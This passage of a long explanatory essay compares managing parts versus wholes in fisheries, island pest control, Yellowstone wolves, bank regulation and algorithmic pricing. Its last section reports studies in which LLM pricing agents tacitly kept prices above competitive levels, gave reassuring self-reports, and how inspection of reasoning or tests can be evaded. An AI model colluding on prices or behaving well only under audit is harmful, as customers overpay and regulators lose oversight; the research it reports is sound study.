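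Anchovy Bay is only a teaching model, and the table changes the fishing of one species at a time. In *Possible ecosystem impacts of applying MSY policies from single-species assessment* (2005), Carl Walters and colleagues examined what would happen if managers applied such targets to every species at once. They used computer models of real ecosystems, fitted to long records of many species' responses to fishing. When they fished each species at the rate its own assessment recommended, the ecosystems generally deteriorated badly, and top predators in particular disappeared. According to the US National Research Council's report on fishing, *Dynamic Changes in Marine Ecosystems* (2006), yields differed greatly from the single-species predictions in most of the 11 ecosystems studied, and a species' position in the food chain did not reliably indicate whether its yield would be higher or lower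 than predicted.

Here every fishery keeps to a target that looks sensible for its own stock, but the ecosystem still deteriorates. This supports the weak claim, though only in models. The modelled policy was also harsher than those most governments have followed. Walters and colleagues applied the maximum rate even to small forage fish, which fleets had often fished only lightly, and this left predators with less alternative food. They concluded that the result supported the established practice of protecting at least some forage fish.

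Their simulations give less support to the strong claim. The simulated ecosystems did better overall when the researchers set fishing at 70 percent of each species' supposed optimum. A manager could apply that reduction to one stock at a time, although the researchers had to model whole ecosystems to learn that it helped. The National Research Council nevertheless warned against treating 70 percent as right for every ecosystem. In some, managers may need to let a species be fished harder than its own optimum to achieve a wider goal.

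Managers also have to decide what the goal is. Cod eat capelin, so leaving enough capelin for a healthy cod stock means catching fewer capelin than the capelin stock could safely sustain. That helps cod crews but hurts capelin crews. On the US east coast, lobster fishers could lose out if cod recovered. Managers who set rules one species at a time still make these choices, but they don't have to acknowledge them.

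### What the cod collapse shows, and what recovered stocks show

The collapse of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, often cited as proof that single-species management fails, happened while the fleet was taking a much larger share of the stock than the managers' own rule allowed. The managers aimed to take about a fifth of the stock each year, but their scientists had overestimated how many cod there were. This was partly because trawlers' catch rates stayed high as the stock shrank, since the remaining cod gathered in dense groups that crews could still find. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, when the stock had almost disappeared, and tens of thousands of people lost their work. Hutchings and Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing, rather than unusually cold water, had caused the collapse.

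The collapse is therefore poor evidence that a system can fail even when each part meets its own standard, because the cod stock did not meet its own. The slow recovery is more informative about interactions between species. Cod remained scarce for decades after the closure, and capelin, a major part of their diet, had also collapsed in the early 1990s. Canada did not reopen the commercial fishery until 2024, with a small catch limit. Some researchers suspect that heavy fishing can push a marine ecosystem into an alternative stable state, but continued catches, poor food supply and natural deaths could also explain the slow recovery.

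The best evidence for managing fish stocks one at a time comes from places where managers measured the stock properly and enforced the limits. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn et al., 2020) compiled data on scientifically assessed stocks that supplied about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached the levels that managers usually aim for. Regions with less developed management had about three times the fishing pressure and half the abundance. Countries that assess their fish also tend to be richer and better governed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rules. Still, so many recoveries would be hard to explain if single-stock rules were useless.

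These are recoveries of individual stocks, and a stock can reach its target while its predators go hungry. For this reason, managers of Atlantic menhaden adopted targets based on the needs of striped bass. *The art of ecosystem based fishery management* (Fogarty, 2014) described the worldwide adoption of such *ecosystem-based management* as "slow and tenuous", even though scientists had been developing its foundations for decades. Managers still rarely use predator–prey models to set annual catch limits.

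A simpler method is already used in the Bering Sea, where US managers cap the combined catch of groundfish such as pollock and cod at two million tonnes a year. If the limits for individual species add up to more than that, managers lower some of them. Fishing crews must still obey limits on particular species, but those limits now depend partly on a total for the ecosystem. The neighbouring Gulf of Alaska has a similar cap, but it has never constrained the groundfish catch there.

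The effect of a catch limit also depends on how the catch is divided among crews. When managers close a fishery as soon as the fleet has landed its total, each crew gains by catching fish before the others do, so crews invest in more powerful boats and the season gets shorter, according to the National Research Council. If each crew has a secure share of the same total, crews no longer have to race, and they generally fish more slowly with a smaller fleet. This is useful evidence for the comparative claim, since the total can be the same in both cases. But secure shares may cost more to monitor, and they do little for species in which nobody holds a share. Managers can extend shares to *bycatch*, the animals that crews catch unintentionally, so that a crew that avoids bycatch can sell its unused allowance.

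### Cats, rabbits and a virus

Macquarie Island, about halfway between Tasmania and Antarctica, had no cats or rabbits until people brought them in the 19th century. The rabbits stripped the vegetation, so in 1978 managers released the myxoma virus, which kills rabbits. Over the next decade rabbit numbers fell from about 130,000 to below 20,000, and plants began to recover. With fewer rabbits to eat, the cats killed more seabirds. Managers then set out to remove the cats and killed the last one in 2000. Within a few years the rabbits had multiplied again and were destroying the vegetation.

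In *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009) attributed the damage to the removal of the cats. They combined rabbit counts with surveys of vegetation plots and satellite images to show how quickly the landscape had changed. They explained the damage as a *trophic cascade*, in which a change in one species' numbers passes through several links of a food web. In this case, the drop in cat numbers led to more rabbits, which reduced the vegetation. In *While the cat's away*, a press notice about the study published by innovations-report, Bergstrom put the resulting cost at about A$24 million and urged conservation agencies to plan for indirect effects.

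Dowding and colleagues disputed this explanation in a reply the same year. They argued that the cats had done little to limit rabbit numbers and that the declining effect of the virus mattered more. Bergstrom's team defended its account. The disagreement is difficult to settle because both controls weakened over much the same period, and there was no comparable island where managers had kept the cats. If Dowding and colleagues were right, the managers had still relied on one control, the virus, and the rabbits returned when it became less effective.

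The next attempt targeted rabbits, rats and mice together. Helicopters spread poisoned bait across the island, and hunters with dogs tracked down the few surviving rabbits. In 2014 the authorities declared the island free of all three. Tussock grass and other native plants recovered, and burrowing seabirds benefited too. Treating the pests as a group had achieved the managers' main goal, but they could not control all the effects. The poison also killed native birds, and brown skuas, large seabirds that had fed on the rabbits, lost an important source of food.

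### Did returning wolves restore Yellowstone's willows?

Wolves have attracted more public attention than rabbits, partly because ecologists often describe them as a *keystone species*, meaning that they affect their community much more than their numbers would suggest. The ecologist Robert Paine introduced the term in 1969, after an experiment in which he removed the starfish from a stretch of rocky shore in Washington State. Mussels, which the starfish had been eating, took over the space, and the number of species there fell from 15 to 8.

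Bringing back a keystone species sometimes reverses the damage caused by its loss. After hunters nearly wiped out Alaska's sea otters, sea urchins multiplied and grazed down the kelp forests. The kelp returned where the otters recovered. Many people hoped for a similar recovery in Yellowstone National Park, where the US government reintroduced wolves in 1995 after an absence of about 70 years.

While the wolves were gone, elk heavily browsed the willows along streams in the north of the park. Beavers eat willow and build dams with it, so they disappeared. According to the Wildlife Society, their dams had raised the water table, which helped the willows grow. Without the dams, the streams cut deeper into their beds and the ground around them dried out. By the time the wolves came back, the willows needed more water as well as protection from elk. Beavers might have supplied that water, but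 they needed tall willows first.

Hobbs, Cooper and colleagues tested these two needs in a 20-year experiment, reported in *Does restoring apex predators to food webs restore ecosystems?* (2024). They fenced some willows to keep browsing animals out, built artificial beaver dams near others, gave some willows both and left the rest alone. According to *Reintroduced carnivores’ impacts on ecosystems are still coming into focus*, the willows with both grew faster than those with only one or neither.

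The fences are the most informative part of the design because they keep elk away from willows more thoroughly than any wolf pack could. If fenced willows still grew slowly on dry ground, even a very large reduction in browsing would not have restored them quickly. The Ecological Society of America's *Apex predators not a quick fix for restoring ecosystems* reports that the researchers concluded the area had settled into an alternative state, mostly grassland, which resisted a return to the old one. They think the loss of predators was the main cause of the change, yet restoring the predators did not undo it. This is the same kind of hysteresis as in the budworm model, and here the effects of the past persist through the water table.

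Ripple and colleagues were much more optimistic in *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction* (2025). They estimated that the average volume of willow crowns along streams in northern Yellowstone had grown by about 1,500 percent between 2001 and 2020, and concluded that the return of large predators had set off an unusually strong trophic cascade. Later that year, MacNulty and colleagues, including Cooper, published a comment disputing this. They objected that Ripple and colleagues had calculated volume from height, so the volumes were not independent evidence of growth, and had compared plots that did not match across years. They also said the analysis neglected other influences on elk, such as human hunters.

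Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. A willow that grew from 60 centimetres to 150 and kept its proportions would have almost 16 times its former volume, an increase of nearly 1,500 percent, but would still be short enough for an elk to eat. Willow volume can therefore increase dramatically along streams that still lack tall willows and beaver dams. The experiment deserves more weight on whether the return of predators was enough to restore the old ecosystem, because Hobbs and colleagues controlled browsing and water themselves. But it covered only a few small streams, and willows may have done better on wetter ground elsewhere in the park.

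Results from Yellowstone may not carry over to other places. Colorado, which began reintroducing wolves in 2023, used hunting to limit its elk while the wolves were gone. It avoided much of the overgrazing that Yellowstone suffered, so its wolves have less damage to repair. A summary of research on large predators by UC Santa Cruz (2025) reports that scientists are starting to identify the conditions under which restoring them brings wider benefits, and concludes that the best policy is to avoid losing them.

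Managers can thus have a great deal of influence over an ecosystem through a keystone species without having much control over it. The people who killed Yellowstone's wolves transformed its streams unintentionally, and their successors could not restore the streams just by returning the wolves. On Macquarie, removing or suppressing one pest repeatedly changed what the others did. The assessed fish stocks show that managers can control a single species quite well if they measure it accurately and enforce their limits. They need to know much more to predict how that species will affect the rest of the sea.

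## Why did rules that made each bank safer not make banking safe?

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 centred on banks that supervisors had been regulating for decades, even though banking is where governing the parts ought to work if it works anywhere. Supervisors can demand to see a bank's accounts, whereas fisheries managers can only estimate how many cod are in the sea.

Bank regulators' main rule concerns *capital*, which is the difference between what a bank owns and what it owes. A bank with loans and bonds worth 100 that owes 92 to its depositors and other lenders has capital of 8. If its assets lose 5 in value, the shareholders bear the loss and the bank can still repay everyone else. If its assets lose 10, it cannot repay everyone in full. Regulators therefore set a minimum ratio of capital to assets, usually with riskier assets weighted more heavily.

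*Microprudential* regulation aims to keep each bank from failing, and *macroprudential* regulation aims to keep the financial system stable. Both apply mostly to banks, but a macroprudential regulator also has to consider what happens when many banks respond to the same shock in the same way.

### When every bank sells at once

Suppose every bank in a country has assets of 100 and capital of 8, and the law requires capital of at least 8 percent of assets. Then the prices of these assets fall by 1 percent. Each bank now has capital of 7 on assets of 99, or 7.1 percent, which is below the minimum. The quickest remedy is to sell assets and use the money to repay debt, which reduces assets but leaves capital at 7. Since 7 is 8 percent of 87.5, each bank has to sell 11.5.

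Selling works if only one bank does it, but if they all sell, there may be too few buyers at the current price. Suppose the sales push prices down by another 2 percent.

| | Assets | Capital | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Prices fall 1% | 99 | 7 | 7.1% |
| Every bank sells 11.5 | 87.5 | 7 | 8% |
| The sales push prices down 2% | 85.75 | 5.25 | 6.1% |

Every bank has done what the law required and is now further from complying than before it sold anything. If the banks try again, each has to shrink its assets to 65.6. Another 2 percent fall in the value of those assets would then leave each with capital of 3.9 and a ratio of 6.1 percent again. The banks lose a quarter of their remaining capital in each round, because they start with capital equal to 8 percent of their assets and lose 2 percent of those assets.

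The example assumes that the banks own the same assets, value them at current prices, hold no capital above the minimum and cannot quickly raise more from shareholders. It also assumes the 2 percent fall, which in a real market would depend on who else was willing to buy. The banks end up with worse ratios than the 7.1 percent they had before selling only if their sales lower prices by more than the original 1 percent shock. If insurers or foreign investors bought enough to keep the fall below 1 percent, the banks' ratios would improve.

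A higher minimum would not solve the problem by itself, because the protection comes from capital above the minimum, which banks can lose without breaking the law. If the law required 10 percent and every bank held exactly 10, a 1 percent fall in prices would leave each with 9 of capital against 99 of assets, or 9.1 percent, and they would all have to sell again. If the law required only 8 percent, banks holding 10 would not have to sell after the same fall.

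### The diagnosis after the crash

*The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues, 2009), written during the crisis, argued that regulators had committed a "fallacy of composition" by assuming that safe banks would add up to a safe system. It considered it a mistake to extend the existing rules to more firms and countries, as many people wanted, because highly regulated institutions had been central to the crisis. It also noted that this was closer to the world's hundredth banking crisis than its first, which made it hard to blame on new financial products.

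They argued that regulation had worsened the usual pattern of crises following booms. Banks and regulators increasingly measured risk from market prices. In a boom, prices rise and fluctuate less, so lending looks safer and banks can lend more with the same capital. When the boom ends, measured risk jumps, and investors want banks to hold more capital just when it is hardest to raise. Because many banks were watching the same prices, they also tended to buy and sell at the same time.

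A bank's failure can hurt its competitors, whereas a car maker's failure can help its rivals sell more cars. When a bank fails, depositors may start to doubt similar banks, its borrowers lose a lender that knew their business, and the banks that traded with it don't know how much they will get back. The failure of the Icelandic bank Glitnir rapidly led to the collapse of Landsbanki and Kaupthing. But when a single trader's losses brought down Barings, the risk of direct contagion was much lower, because other banks did not share its problem. The danger from a bank's failure therefore depends partly on how much it resembles other banks, which a supervisor cannot learn by examining that bank alone.

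The crisis only partly supports the weak claim, that sound parts do not guarantee a sound whole, because some of the parts were not very sound. Banks had moved risks into separate vehicles that escaped the capital rules. Brunnermeier and colleagues also thought that Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender that failed in 2007, might have survived with the same assets if it had borrowed for longer terms. A supervisor could have spotted that weakness by looking at Northern Rock alone. So they wanted to keep microprudential rules and add macroprudential ones.

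### What bankers borrowed from ecologists

Robert May, whose theorem showed that stable species can form an unstable community, took up the same problem in banking before the worst of the crisis. In *Ecology for bankers* (February 2008), May, Levin and Sugihara compared managing risk one firm at a time with managing fish one species at a time. They reported that comparatively little money went into studying risk to the whole financial system, although system-wide failures are hugely expensive.

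On an average day, just over 5,000 banks sent money through Fedwire, a payment network run by the US Federal Reserve. Only about 0.3 percent of the possible links between them were in use, so the average bank dealt with about 15 others. A few hubs dealt with thousands, and 66 banks accounted for three-quarters of the value transferred. The hubs mostly dealt with small banks, much as the best-connected species in networks of plants and pollinators mostly interact with poorly connected ones.

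A network like this can easily survive the loss of a bank picked at random, but losing a hub is much more serious. Foresters limit the spread of fire with firebreaks, and health officials limit an epidemic by vaccinating the people likely to infect the most others. May and colleagues suggested that dividing a financial network into compartments might similarly limit the spread of bank failures, but warned that the wrong divisions could stop money from reaching banks that needed it.

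Extra links between banks can make a system safer or more dangerous. Suppose a bank with assets of 100 owes 72 to depositors and 20 to other banks, and then loses 20. After paying its depositors, it has 8 left for the other banks, which lose 12 in total. If a single bank with capital of 8 made the whole loan, that bank fails too. If four banks, each with capital of 8, lent 5 each, they each lose 3 and survive. But if falling prices had already reduced their capital to 2.5 each, all four would fail. In *Systemic risk*, May and Arinaminpathy (2009) used simple models, which they called "mathematical caricatures", to study how the capital of individual banks affects the whole system.

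Similarity between banks creates a different problem. In a hypothetical example, two assets will each end the year worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely and neither affecting the other. A bank fails if its holdings are worth less than 10.

- If each of two banks buys one asset, each bank has a 10 percent chance of failing, and there is a 1 percent chance that both fail.
- If each bank instead buys half of each asset, it fails only if the average of the two values is below 10. The chance of this is 2 percent, but the banks are now identical, so if one fails the other does too.

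A supervisor who examined either bank alone would see its risk drop from 10 percent to 2, although the chance of losing the whole system has doubled. In *Rethinking the financial network* (2009), Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England described the real network in similar terms. He argued that it had become more complex and more uniform over the previous decade, which made it both robust and fragile, like a tropical rainforest.

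Haldane and May developed the comparison together in *Nature* in 2011, and the journal printed two replies. In one, *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, the physicist Neil Johnson objected that a paper plane helps explain flight, but nobody would board one the size of a 747. In models of complex systems, a tiny change in the assumptions can turn a stable result into an unstable one. Traders and the links between them can also change at the click of a mouse, which standard models of food webs and epidemics do not allow for. Johnson wanted rigorous tests against financial data before anyone proposed policies.

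The economist Thomas Lux was much more sympathetic. He thought economists had neglected how agents interact by modelling a single "representative" agent, and that they should take structural similarities between banking and ecosystems seriously. But he also wanted them to study how banks choose whom to deal with, which an analogy cannot explain.

May and colleagues had themselves pointed out in 2008 that a bank run, unlike a storm, becomes more likely when people expect one. This difference and Johnson's objection are good reasons not to use an ecological formula to set a bank's capital. They are weaker reasons to reject the idea that hubs need more capital, because Brunnermeier and colleagues reached much the same conclusion without ecology, by considering the costs that one bank's failure imposes on others.

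### Capital rules that depend on the whole system

The central proposal in Brunnermeier and colleagues' report was to raise capital requirements when credit grows unusually fast and lower them when the boom ends. They wanted these changes to follow mainly from a fixed rule, because supervisors already had the discretion to restrain lending but found it hard to use while lenders, borrowers and politicians were all enjoying the boom.

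Regulators adopted a version of this idea in 2010 as the *countercyclical capital buffer*. In the forced-sale example, the law would require 10 percent capital in normal times, and regulators would lower the requirement to 8 percent when prices fell. A bank with 9 in capital and 99 in assets would then comply without selling anything. So a rule for individual banks can in principle prevent forced sales, if regulators set it according to the state of the whole system. It might still fail if frightened investors demanded more capital than the law required.

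In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, kept the UK buffer at 2 percent of risk-weighted assets. The Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025) cites the low total debt of households and companies, and credit conditions in line with the economic outlook. These reasons concern the economy, although the banks have to hold the buffer. The rate was still 2 percent in November 2026, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026).

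The committee requires banks to hold a buffer of capital even when there is no credit boom, and had earlier raised the normal rate from 1 percent to 2. According to Mondaq's *Bank of England published Financial Stability Report and assessment of bank capital*, the higher rate allows the committee to release capital to support lending when a shock arrives. The policy therefore depends less on recognising a boom in time, but banks have to hold the extra capital in ordinary years too.

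Regulators also impose surcharges on *systemically important* banks, those whose failure would do the most damage. A uniform rule might try to give every bank the same chance of failing, say one in a thousand each year. But if a hub's failure would cost the country a hundred times as much as a small bank's, the hub's chance of failing would have to be one in a hundred thousand for the expected cost to be equal. The international standard agreed after the crisis sets the surcharge at 1 to 3.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, based on a score that compares each bank with other large banks on measures such as size, links to other firms and how hard it would be to replace. A bank's score can therefore change because its competitors have changed.

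### Asking fifty firms what they would do

A regulator cannot learn from capital rules how firms will react to one another in a crisis. The Bank of England tried to find out by asking around 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds. It called the exercise the *system-wide exploratory scenario* and described it as the first of its kind in the world (Bank of England, 2024). A conventional stress test assesses whether each bank could survive a shock, while this one examined how the firms' responses would affect each other and the markets they shared.

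In the scenario, a geopolitical crisis hits markets for ten working days. Yields on UK government bonds (gilts) rise by 1.15 percentage points, the extra interest on corporate bonds rises by 1.3 points, and a hedge fund defaults. In the first round, the firms worked out their losses and reported what they would do. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to the size of the market and checked whether firms' expectations of each other matched. It then made the scenario worse to reflect the combined effect of those answers, and asked the firms to reconsider in a second round.

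Firms other than banks faced about £94 billion in calls for *margin*, the cash or securities that a trader must hand over when a position loses value or becomes riskier. They met most of these calls by pledging securities. Many also expected to borrow more through *repo*, a loan secured by a bond that the borrower sells and promises to buy back. But the banks generally did not plan to lend more through repo at the start of the shock, and some might not have renewed existing loans. The firms could not all have carried out their plans, even if each plan looked reasonable on its own. This supports the weak claim well because the plans came from real firms.

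The exercise also showed how a rule that helped protect one market could add to the pressure on another. In 2022 a sudden rise in gilt yields forced sales by liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which pension schemes use to hold gilts with borrowed money. Regulators then asked the funds to hold enough collateral to withstand a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points. In the exercise, the gilt market coped, partly because of these larger buffers. But the funds then asked pension schemes for money to rebuild their buffers, and some schemes planned to sell corporate bonds to raise it. Other firms wanted to sell corporate bonds too, and the Bank concluded that this market could suffer a "jump to illiquidity", in which sellers far outnumber buyers and prices have to fall rapidly.

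These results are based on what firms said they would do, and firms might behave differently in a real panic. The results also depend on the positions firms held in October 2023, when hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market. During 2024, hedge funds became large net borrowers. The Bank of England therefore put more weight on what it learned about firms' behaviour than on the exact figures.

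Some of the follow-up would change how firms deal with each other, as a trading halt on a stock exchange does, rather than how strong each firm is. The Bank of England's *Enhancing the resilience of the gilt repo market* describes work to make central clearing easier to use. In central clearing, a clearing house stands between borrower and lender. Links to the clearing house would replace many separate links between firms, and the clearing house itself would have to be extremely safe.

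The Bank is now running a second exercise, on private markets, where investors finance companies outside public exchanges. According to The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026), 46 firms agreed to take part, and a final report is due in 2027. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that the Bank was considering a similar test for AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that AI is connecting financial firms more closely through shared technologies and suppliers, and that recent incidents show how hard it is to control groups of interacting AI agents.

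### Do macroprudential rules work?

Banking crises are rare, which makes it hard to measure whether macroprudential rules prevent them, so most studies look at lending instead. *Effects of Macroprudential Policy* (Araujo et al., 2020) combined more than 6,000 estimates from 58 studies. On average the rules affected credit, though some types of rule had much larger effects than others. The effects on house prices were weaker and less certain. Tightening the rules had a larger effect than loosening them, which is a concern for the countercyclical buffer because it should help most when regulators release it.

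From 2000, Spain required its banks to build up extra reserves in good years. Jiménez and colleagues (2017) found that when the crisis came, companies whose banks had larger reserves got more credit and were more likely to survive. But the reserves were far too small to cover the losses from Spain's property crash, and the government needed European help to rescue its banks in 2012.

Lending can also move to firms that the rules do not cover. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) studied years in which UK regulators set different capital requirements for different banks. When regulators tightened a bank's requirement, it lent less, but UK branches of foreign banks, which were exempt, lent more. This leakage offset about a third of the reduction, so the rules still reduced lending overall. Brunnermeier and colleagues had recommended giving the country where a bank lends more responsibility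 for regulating it, which could reduce this leakage.

Bank regulators have less control over lending that moves to investment funds and other non-banks. Cizel and colleagues (2019) found that when macroprudential rules reduced bank credit, non-bank credit tended to grow, especially in richer countries. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) calls for a macroprudential approach to non-banks as well.

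Banks may still be exposed to a risk after they stop taking it directly, because many of them lend to the funds that take it instead. The Bank of England reported in November that hedge funds selling assets to cut their borrowing had apparently contributed to a rise in French government bond yields. There was little effect on other markets, but the Bank warned that in a severe crisis similar sales could cause losses at the banks that lend to the funds.

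## Can competition be protected by inspecting each pricing algorithm?

Competition authorities have much the same problem as bank supervisors. They want prices to stay close to costs, which depends on how sellers react to each other. But they can most easily examine one seller at a time or, increasingly, the program that sets one seller's prices.

Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs each of them £4, and set prices in whole pounds. A hundred customers a day go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both shops charge £10, each makes a profit of £300 a day. A shop that cuts its price to £9 gets every customer and makes £500. But if the other shop responds by cutting to £6 and the first matches it, each makes only £100 a day from then on. A shop that expects this response will leave its price at £10. If neither shop expected it, they would keep undercutting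 each other until the price reached £6, where a further cut would not raise profit.

The shops can stay at £10 without communicating, and in the United States this is generally legal. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) reports that US courts now look for an express agreement, partly because a judge could hardly order a firm to ignore how its rivals will react.

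### Programs that learn not to undercut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed that simulated programs could discover this pattern. The programs used Q-learning, which means they tried different prices, kept updating their estimates of how profitable each price was in each situation, and increasingly chose the best one. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, and they punished price cuts for a while before gradually returning to high prices. Nobody had told them to do this, so an inspector who read their source code would find no intent to collude, as Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*.

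Den Boer and colleagues (2022) studied the same kind of program but thought the simulations were not enough to show that it systematically learns to collude. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested every pairing of seven standard learning programs, including each program against a copy of itself. After ten million rounds, prices were competitive in 25 of the 28 markets. In one of the exceptions, two copies of the same program kept prices near the maximum, although each learned only from its own profits, not from its rival's prices. High prices can therefore come from poor learning as well as from fear of retaliation. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) does not count all high algorithmic prices as collusion, though customers pay too much either way.

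Assad and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations. They could not observe which stations had bought pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. In markets with two stations, profit margins rose when both had apparently adopted the software, but not when only one had. An inspector who studied the software at a station whose rival still set prices by hand would have had no reason to worry.

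### Language models and harmless-looking instructions

Q-learning programs need long training before they price well, which made some economists doubt that firms would use them. Language models do not need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents saw each other's past prices and kept notes for themselves, but could not communicate. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92.

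The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. One told the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability", and the other reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but much higher with the first, sometimes exceeding the monopoly price. The reminder gave the agents no new information, since agents with either version said yes every time the researchers asked whether a lower price would sell more.

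To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues restarted the experiment from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a price about 0.04 higher, on average, than it had originally. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. This is good evidence that avoiding a price war was one reason the agents kept prices high, though the effect of a single sentence was small.

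Newer models have produced similar results, to varying degrees. In February 2026 the same team repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. Prices averaged 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices were above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the first version and 29 percent with the second.

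The way a firm uses a model can matter as much as the instructions it gives the model. Bichler and colleagues found that agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high, even when the products were identical, which makes undercutting most tempting. Other agents saw only a summary of the profits from their own past prices, and every 25 rounds they chose a set of prices from which a computer drew at random. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level. A firm might choose the second arrangement just to save money, since it uses the model less often. An inspector who looked only at the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

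### What an inspector could look at

The obvious ways to inspect a pricing algorithm all have serious weaknesses. The source code of a neural network reveals little about how the network will behave. An authority could test a program in a laboratory, but only in a small fraction of the situations the program might encounter. A seller could also design the program to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions controls.

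Asking the program is even less reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into collusion, it replied that it would not. A merchant could believe that answer and still end up charging collusive prices.

An inspector could also read the reasoning that an agent writes before it sets a price. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested this idea on nine language models and found that how faithfully a model reported its reasoning did not correspond to whether it colluded. The most collusive model openly stated its cooperative intent, which an inspector might have caught. But the model whose written reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions also kept prices above the competitive level. Lee and Park concluded that reading the reasoning is not enough by itself.

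### Testing for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose that authorities instead check each seller's record of prices and sales. The test is based on *regret*, which is how much more the seller would have earned by following a simple alternative if its rivals had charged the same prices.

Suppose the two shops both charge £10 on three of ten days and £6 on the other seven. The table shows what one shop earns and what it would have earned with other prices.

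| The shop's prices | Three days when the rival charges £10 | Seven days when the rival charges £6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the rival's (actual) | £900 | £700 | £1,600 |
| £9 every day | £1,500 | £0 | £1,500 |
| £6 every day | £600 | £700 | £1,300 |
| £9 instead of £10, otherwise unchanged | £1,500 | £700 | £2,200 |

*Best-in-hindsight regret* compares the shop's earnings with those from the best single price. Here that price is £9, which would have earned less than the shop made, so the shop has no regret of this kind. *Swap regret*, which Hartline and colleagues also call calibrated regret, is stricter. It measures how much more the shop could have earned by replacing one of its prices with another whenever it used that price. Charging £9 instead of £10 would have earned an extra £600 over the ten days, so the shop's swap regret is £60 a day.

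The calculation leaves out retaliation by design. A shop that stays at £10 because it fears a price war is passing up an immediate profit, which counts as regret in the test.

Best-in-hindsight regret is too weak a test, because two shops with this record would both pass while charging an average of £7.20. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) shows that sellers can pass it with prices far higher than that, although the common programs of this type that it simulated settled on competitive prices. Low swap regret gives a much stronger guarantee. If every seller's swap regret shrinks towards zero, the market approaches a competitive outcome. According to Bichler and colleagues, each firm's average profit in a market for identical goods like this one then falls to at most the margin of a single price step. For the two shops, that is £1 on each of the hundred customers,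 or £100 a day.

At least in these models, a rule that each seller can follow separately secures a competitive price, which is a counterexample to the strong claim. To audit a seller, the authority needs only that seller's data, and the seller can comply whatever its rivals do. But the data include how many customers the seller gained or lost at each price, which depends on its rivals, so the audit examines a single seller as it operates in the market.

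An auditor has to estimate what the seller would have earned at prices it did not charge. The original method required the seller to try every price occasionally. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) dropped this requirement in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* by having the auditor make the least favourable assumption about untried prices. Halving the regret that the auditor tolerates still takes about four times as much data.

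A seller can also pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs than it does. If both shops always charged £10, each would have high swap regret at its true cost of £4, but none if its cost were £9. In a simulation by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learning sellers with high prices failed when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, and passed when the auditor allowed for a wide range of costs. So the authority must find out what costs are reasonable in that industry, which it can't learn from the seller's prices alone.

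Auditing sellers separately can also miss links between them. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that bidders in an auction can reduce the seller's revenue by making their bids rise and fall together, even though each bidder's record looks exactly as it would under competition.

### When only one seller passes

Prices can also stay high if only one of the two sellers passes the regret test. Suppose the first shop uses a program with low swap regret, while the second tosses a coin each morning to choose between charging £10 and £7, whatever the first shop does.

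The first shop does best by charging £9. It then gets every customer on the days when the second charges £10, and makes £250 a day on average. It could win every customer every day by charging £6, but would make only £200 a day. The second shop makes £300 on the days it charges £7 and nothing on the others, an average of £150. Customers pay £8 on average, and both shops make more than the £100 each would make if both charged £6. The second shop ignores the first one's prices, so there is no threat of retaliation.

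*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. It holds whenever the first seller uses a program whose regret shrinks towards zero and the second earns at least as much as it would by choosing prices at random. The prices the theorem guarantees are well below the monopoly price, but the paper's numerical results suggest that prices reach at least 74 percent of it. The result undermines the common view among economists that high prices require either threats or a seller that fails to maximise profit.

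It undermines the regret audit less, because the second seller would fail that audit. With its rival at £9, the coin-tossing shop could have made £400 a day by charging £8, so its swap regret is £250 a day. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues accept that prices become competitive if both sellers have low swap regret. In 2025 Hartline, Wang and Zhang argued that manipulation is a flaw in the audit only if the manipulator can pass too. They showed that this can happen with the weaker, best-in-hindsight test, which is another reason to prefer swap regret.

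The exchange does show that auditing most sellers may not be enough. UK capital rules lost some of their effect because branches of foreign banks were exempt, and a single seller exempt from audits could similarly keep prices high for everyone.

### Changing the market instead

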